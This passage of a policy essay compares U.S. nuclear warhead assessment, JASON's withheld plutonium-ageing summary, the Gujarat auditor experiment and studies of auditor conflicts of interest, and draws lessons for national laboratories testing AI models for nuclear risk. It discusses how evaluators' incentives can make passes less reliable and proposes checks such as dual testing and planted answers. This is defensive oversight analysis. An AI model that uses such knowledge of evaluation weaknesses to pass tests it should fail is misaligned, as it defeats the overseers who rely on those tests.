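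Each report goes through three to five drafts, which the other laboratories and the NNSA review. The NNSA instructed the laboratories not to use the reports to advocate for particular upgrades or facilities. That was a sensible precaution, because a worrying finding can bring in money for new equipment. A laboratory can also have the opposite incentive, since its director might hesitate to admit that the laboratory's own warhead has a fault.

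The directors must say in their letters whether the country needs an underground nuclear test to resolve any problem. They report whether each warhead still meets the standards it met when the laboratory first certified it, but they do not recertify it each year. According to GAO, officials would immediately report an urgent need for a test rather than wait for the next letter.

### Rivals, red teams and retired experts

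The law allows but does not require the NNSA to set up "dual validation teams", which check a warhead using experts from whichever design laboratory, Los Alamos or Livermore, is not responsible for it. The team must have access to data from all stockpile inspections and past nuclear tests, do its own calculations and pursue its own experiments. Another provision of the U.S. Code calls for each laboratory to have full access to all weapons data so that peer review can be rigorous.

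Every laboratory director must have at least one red team, with members from the other two laboratories. Laboratory officials told GAO that red team members could interview staff without telling management first, and that some members were retired, which people at the laboratories thought made them more independent. But the teams had no separate budgets and could not run experiments or collect data. They could tell a director that a calculation looked wrong, though they depended on the laboratory to redo it.

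Each director's letter must summarize and discuss the red team's findings. Dissent can therefore reach people outside the laboratory, though the director writes the summary. Livermore and Sandia shared the findings fairly widely with their staff, while Los Alamos gave them to the director and senior weapons managers.

Strategic Command provides a check from outside the Energy Department. Its commander relies on a panel that holds a week-long conference each June and reports where it disagrees with the laboratories. Most of the panel's members have retired from the laboratories or the military, or have worked for large defence contractors, so they probably share many of the laboratories' assumptions. But the commander has reason to want the truth about a warhead, because a war plan could fail if it relies on one that doesn't work.

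The rule against altering the letters protects their authors from the two secretaries. The provision for a direct briefing also means that a president who disliked the letters could not keep Congress from hearing about them simply by doing nothing. Another law protects a laboratory director who gives the president or Congress a professional opinion about the stockpile, but it does not clearly protect a physicist several levels below. The experience of Rosen and the Oak Ridge researchers suggests that lower-level staff may need protection most.

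Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this process works, because the letters are classified. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence*, a staff member said that every year the laboratory can give the country's leaders "confidence in the health of the U.S. nuclear stockpile". The warheads may well deserve that confidence, but a laboratory that describes the assessment as a way to provide confidence might find it awkward to report doubts.

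### JASON and the withheld summary

The government sometimes asks for a judgment from outside the laboratories by turning to JASON, a group of scientists, most of them academics, that has advised it on defence since around 1960. Many members have security clearances. The non-profit MITRE administers JASON's studies, and the agencies that want advice pay for them, so the group is independent of the laboratories but not of government money. When the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON in 2019, the NNSA intervened to keep the group running.

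JASON has studied the ageing of plutonium, which forms the core, or "pit", of a nuclear weapon. Radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, although some of the damage repairs itself. In 2006 JASON found that, considering only plutonium ageing, most warhead types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. In a short letter in 2019, JASON urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible" while continuing research. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026), JASON said in the letter that it did not have enough time for a full study.

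Congress then paid for a full study, which JASON finished in March 2026. By then the NNSA was trying to speed up pit production. A February memo set Los Alamos the goal of making 60 pits a year by the end of 2028 (Liang, 2026, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*). The earlier plan was for 30 a year there and 50 at a new plant in South Carolina. Los Alamos was therefore one of the laboratories supplying the evidence on whether plutonium was ageing and one of the sites that would make the replacement pits.

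The NNSA had a two-page summary of the study marked unclassified, but the copy it gave the Union of Concerned Scientists in July had all the text of the findings blacked out. The redactions on the copy from JASON cite the Freedom of Information Act's fifth exemption, which mostly protects advice and discussion inside the government, and not the exemption for classified information. The public had until 16 July to comment on the NNSA's draft environmental statement on pit production, and SRS Watch complained in *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026) that people had to comment without seeing the study. Lawyers for opponents of the plan had asked for the study ten days before the deadline.

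Dylan Spaulding, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that withholding unclassified material raised the question of whether the NNSA was suppressing analysis that ran counter to its programme. His statement appeared in the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), which noted that the public had received unclassified summaries of both earlier analyses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* covered one of these releases. The NNSA does not appear to have explained publicly why it handled the new summary differently, or why it then released the text on 7 August.

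### What JASON found, and what each side made of it

JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) found that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the observed degradation does not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. But JASON reported that some ageing effects began to appear after 2010, and it gave no new estimate of how long pits will last. It expected updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal year 2030.

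JASON told the NNSA and its laboratories to prioritize both experiments that compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction and establishing pit production capabilities that "may be needed" if ageing causes problems later. It did not say how many pits the country should make or how soon.

In August, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), Spaulding said that the study showed plutonium ageing posed no risk to the integrity of the existing stockpile and that the new pits were for new warheads. He seems right that ageing is a weak reason for hurrying, but his claim about risk is too strong, because JASON's conclusion concerned present performance and left the future open. In October, the summary line of Spaulding and Asplund's *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium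 pits* (2026) went further and described ageing as a problem that elite scientists say doesn't exist, although JASON had said that ageing does occur, slowly.

Ageing is only one of the NNSA's reasons for making new pits. In passages of its draft environmental statement quoted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, the agency argued that existing facilities could not meet its production requirements, that Congress had ordered more capacity, and that new pits would reduce the risks from ageing. It rejected relying only on stored pits because these are ageing too and would not allow some safety improvements. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, argued in 2021 that nobody could prove the old pits would fail or that they would work, so it was best to make new ones at once.

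The case for precaution has some merit. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that the NNSA expects to finish the South Carolina plant between late 2031 and mid-2035. A government that waited for clear signs of trouble before building it might therefore wait too long. JASON's recommendation allows for that argument but doesn't support the NNSA's pace. The agency would have had a stronger answer to its critics if it had published the summary in March and made the argument openly.

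The outside panel thus did its job reasonably well, reaching a finding that was inconvenient for the NNSA even though it relied on information from the agency's own laboratories. The failure came afterwards, when the NNSA was able to withhold the finding from the public for more than four months. The release of a second review was similarly delayed. James Danly, the deputy secretary of energy, ordered an internal study of the pit programme in August 2025, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued the following July to obtain it.

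### What testers of AI models could borrow

The dual validation team is the most useful precedent for nuclear tests of AI. The NNSA could give two laboratories separate unrestricted copies of a new model and have each draw out its abilities and grade the answers without seeing the other's results. If the two disagreed, they would have to explain why. This would catch some mistaken low grades, which the one-way review in OpenAI's tests of o1 could not. The second laboratory would also notice if the first had stopped too early in drawing out the model's abilities.

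The laboratories could also report margins and uncertainties. A tester who says only that a model is below the threshold for concern leaves out how close it came and how much better it might do with more effort. A model far below the threshold might not need another full test after a small update, but one that fell just below it in a hurried test probably would. Expert opinions would be harder to quantify than the properties of plutonium, but even rough ranges would help officials decide where to spend limited time.

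The practice of written dissent could be applied to AI testing with little change. The head of the testing team could write a letter on each major model, including any disagreement among the graders, and the NNSA could add comments but not edit the text. If the secretary of energy did not pass the letter on by a set date, the team could brief the congressional committees directly. This rule would have helped in 2026, when the White House told agencies to stop using Claude and outsiders could not tell whether testing continued. The protection should also cover individual graders, who have less power than a laboratory director.

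A cleared outside panel could review a sample of the questions, answers and grades from AI tests each year. It could be modeled on JASON or on GAO, which gave a House committee a classified briefing on the NNSA's plutonium research and published an unclassified summary. GAO works for Congress, so the Energy Department does not control its reports as the NNSA controlled JASON's summary, though classification still limits what GAO can publish. Any law creating such a panel should set a deadline for publishing its unclassified findings. Because a professor can come to rely on Claude as easily as a weapons scientist can, panel members would need to disclose which AI models they use.

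### One sponsor, the same suppliers

The second laboratory would be a weaker check on an AI model than on a warhead. Los Alamos and Livermore have competed to design nuclear weapons for decades, and GAO described a competition under way in 2006 for a replacement warhead. A Livermore physicist who finds a flaw in a Los Alamos design might help her own laboratory and will earn some professional credit. Neither laboratory designed Claude or GPT-5.6, so neither gains an advantage over its rival by finding that either model is dangerous. Such a finding may even hurt both laboratories if they want the next model.

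Having each laboratory test the models it uses least would help somewhat. Los Alamos might test Claude, while Livermore tested OpenAI's models. But the copy of o3 at Los Alamos serves researchers at all three laboratories, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all pledged products to the wider programme. As the laboratories come to use the same few suppliers, it will get harder to find a laboratory with no stake in a given model.

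The two laboratories also share a sponsor, the NNSA, which oversees all three nuclear weapons laboratories (GAO, *National Nuclear Security Administration*, 2026). If the agency's leaders wanted a quick or favourable result, they could limit the time and money for both laboratories' tests. In the warhead assessment, the military's separate report reduces this problem. A nuclear test of an AI model has no obvious equivalent to the commander of Strategic Command, who is outside the Energy Department, has enough expertise and would suffer directly from a lenient answer.

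A second laboratory's test can add much less assurance when both laboratories share a weakness. Suppose each laboratory would miss a dangerous ability in one test out of five. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss it only once in 25 times. If half of each laboratory's misses came from a common cause, such as poor instructions from the developer or a deadline that the NNSA set for both, they would both miss it about once in nine times, which is still better than relying on one laboratory.

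Warhead scientists can check their simulations against more than a thousand past nuclear explosions and against parts from real weapons, but nobody can run a comparable experiment to see whether an AI model would enable a terrorist group to build a bomb. Two teams assessing a model could therefore agree and both be wrong without finding out. A 14-month cycle suits a warhead that stays in service for decades, but it would be far too slow for AI models.

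AI may be making the yearly warhead assessment less independent. GAO lists AI among the tools the NNSA uses to design, certify and assess nuclear weapons, and Los Alamos planned to use o3 to study how plutonium ages. If both design laboratories relied on the same model to write code or interpret data, they could make the same mistake, and a review by the rival laboratory would be less likely to catch it. The laboratories could guard against this by having the reviewing team use a different developer's model, or none.

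## How an auditor's pay and assignment changed its reports: a field experiment in Gujarat

The weapons laboratories' tests of AI models are secret, so evidence on how conflicts of interest affect an evaluator's verdicts has to come from fields where someone else can repeat the measurement. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, then had other experts repeat the auditors' readings (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

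### Auditors whom the plants chose

A court set up Gujarat's audit system in 1996. Plants with a high potential for pollution had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though the regulator could strike off an auditor for filing inaccurate reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants under this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. Because plants could shop around, an auditor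 could also win business by being known as lenient.

### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly assign 233 of the plants to a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

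Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones for both groups.

### How often auditors falsely reported compliance

| Second-year readings | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor, central pay, rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
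| Within the legal limit, according to rechecks | About 56% | About 62% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | About 5 points |

The gap is the study's estimate of how often auditors falsely reported compliance. The new system reduced it by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80%. The estimate is a share of readings, not plants, because auditors measured several pollutants at each plant.

Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading can differ from a recheck. But chance should produce errors in both directions, and under the old system most errors understated the plant's pollution. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the rechecks. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

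Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. This suggests that the system affected the reports at least as much as the auditors' honesty did. A government that wants strict tests of AI models should therefore not rely only on choosing conscientious testers.

Some false reporting continued under the new system. For the same smoke particles, 39% of the assigned auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

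### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they gave reasons for thinking those readings were genuine.

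The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Emissions fell most among the dirtiest plants, many of which presumably remained above the limit. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up over 70% of the regulator's actions when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

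More accurate reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. A stricter test of an AI model for nuclear risks would have the same limitation if neither the developer nor the government had decided what to do about a bad result.

### Which change made the difference

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Every plant under the new system had a randomly assigned, centrally paid auditor whose work was subject to rechecks, and all these auditors moved to accuracy-based pay in the second year. The sample was too small to test the changes separately.

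Reported pollution at the plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy-based pay began. The bonus probably made auditors more truthful, though something else that changed for those plants at the same time could have caused the jump. The rechecks may also have helped on their own. Late in the experiment, auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system if the colleges had recently rechecked their work, possibly because they realized that rechecks could happen there too.

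Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can keep the higher fee and still make up the readings. If plants can choose their auditors, an auditor can still win business by being known as lenient, even if its work is rechecked. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

The weapons laboratories already have something like the first two parts of the Gujarat reform, since a developer does not choose among rival laboratories and the government pays for the work. They may lack rechecks and a reward for accuracy, and the Gujarat results do not show how much those two would achieve by themselves.

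### Accounting firms that also sell consulting

The Gujarat auditors depended on the plants for their audit fees. A weapons laboratory's conflict comes from having a second relationship with the developer, besides testing its models. Accounting firms are a closer parallel in this respect, because they often sell consulting and other services to the companies they audit.

One study did find signs that auditors let executives adjust profit figures when companies paid them high fees for other services. Researchers at MIT, Michigan State and Stanford examined 3,074 American companies that disclosed their auditors' fees in early 2001, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. More than 95% of them bought other services from their auditor. Companies that paid high fees for these services were more likely to report profits that exactly matched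 analysts' forecasts or beat them by one cent a share, and less likely to fall just short. A typical company's chance of matching or just beating the forecast was 8% higher if its share of such fees put it in the top quarter of companies rather than the bottom quarter. But the researchers found no such pattern for small increases in profit over the previous year.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, looked instead at "going concern" opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. Such a warning makes it harder for the company to raise money, so an auditor that also earns large consulting fees from the company might hesitate to issue one. They found no significant association between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to issue these warnings.

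The two findings are compatible. An auditor might give in to a client over a penny of profit, where the accounting rules leave room for judgment, and still refuse to hide a likely bankruptcy. If AI testers behave similarly, a conflict of interest would affect borderline grades more than the grade of a model that clearly explains how to build a bomb.

*The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviewed 124 studies of this question. Most found no significant effect on actual audit quality, though most British studies linked higher consulting fees to worse audits. Tax advice was sometimes associated with better audits. The effect on perceived quality was mostly negative, since investors tended to place less trust in the accounts of companies that bought a lot of consulting from their auditors.

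The review is a good reason not to assume that a laboratory's use of a model must corrupt its tests. However, the studies mostly show only the net effect of consulting, which can teach an auditor more about a company while also making the auditor reluctant to offend it. These two effects may cancel out, and the same could be true for a laboratory that uses the model it tests.

Audit quality is also hard to measure. Quick and colleagues point out weaknesses in every common measure. Going concern opinions, for example, are imperfect because a company may recover after a warning or fail despite a reasonable decision not to give one. They also note that journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so the true effect on actual quality may be even weaker than published studies suggest.

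Investors can eventually learn something about an auditor when a company it audited collapses or has to correct its accounts. The public has no similar record for tests of AI models' nuclear risks, and would not want to wait for failures to create one. Doubts about a laboratory's independence could therefore last longer than doubts about an accounting firm's, even if the laboratory's tests were sound.

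### What a pass is worth

Some invented numbers illustrate how much a tester's leniency can matter. If 20% of new models are dangerous and the tester wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, then out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 760 of the 800 safe ones pass.

| | Tester catches 90% of dangerous models | Tester catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 80 |
| All models that pass | 780 | 840 |
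| Chance that a model is dangerous after a pass | About 2.6% | About 9.5% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a flag | About 82% | 75% |

A pass from the more lenient tester still lowers the estimated risk from 20% to roughly 10%, but that is almost four times the estimate after a pass from the stricter tester. A flag means much the same from either. Leniency therefore mainly makes a pass less informative, and a pass is the result a developer is most likely to publicize. A bias towards harshness would mainly make a flag less informative.

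Outsiders could not tell the two testers apart by counting passes, because the stricter tester and the more lenient one would each pass about eight models in ten on average. Someone who thought the two kinds of tester equally likely would put the risk after a pass at about 6%, even if the tester was in fact the strict one. Evidence that the tester was accurate would make the same pass more reassuring.

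The real share of dangerous models is unknown and may be far below 20%. If it were 1%, a model that passed would have about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous with the stricter tester and 0.4% with the more lenient one. The ratio would still be about four to one, but whether the difference mattered would depend on how much harm a dangerous model could do.

### How far the comparison holds

The weapons laboratories are more independent of AI developers than the Gujarat auditors were of the plants they audited. Congress funds the laboratories, so a developer that dislikes a result cannot refuse to pay for the test. Plants in Gujarat could also shop for a lenient auditor, and there were 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Developers cannot do the same because very few organizations can lawfully compare a model's answers with nuclear secrets.

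In Gujarat, about three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, often claiming that the requirement did not apply to them. The new system did not significantly change this share, and some evidence suggests that the dirtiest plants were among those that submitted no audit under the old system. Voluntary testing of AI models for nuclear risks has the same weakness, since better incentives for the tester make no difference when a developer doesn't submit its model.

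The laboratories also have a reason of their own to be strict, because preventing nuclear proliferation is part of their mission, whereas Gujarat's auditors earned nothing from cleaner rivers. A weapons scientist who has studied how terrorists or a hostile state might get a bomb is likely to take it seriously when a model offers useful help with getting one. Finding a real danger would be a professional success for her, but if she passed a model that later helped someone build a bomb, she would have failed at one of her laboratory's central tasks.

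This makes the kind of routine fabrication seen in Gujarat unlikely at the laboratories. The mission offers less protection in borderline cases, where a tester can sincerely believe that a lower grade will do no harm. It can even give the laboratories a reason to keep a model, because they also want AI for their work against proliferation. The Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty to keep reactors safe but still withheld its experts' doubts from the public.

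Grading a model's answer also takes more judgment than measuring smoke, so a lenient grade is harder to prove than a false reading. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that could help, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. The NNSA could ask scientists with security clearances to write some dangerous answers and some harmless ones, mix them with a model's real answers, and measure what share of the planted dangerous answers the graders caught. It might be able to publish that share without revealing the answers. This would test only the grading, so the NNSA would still need a second laboratory to check the elicitation.
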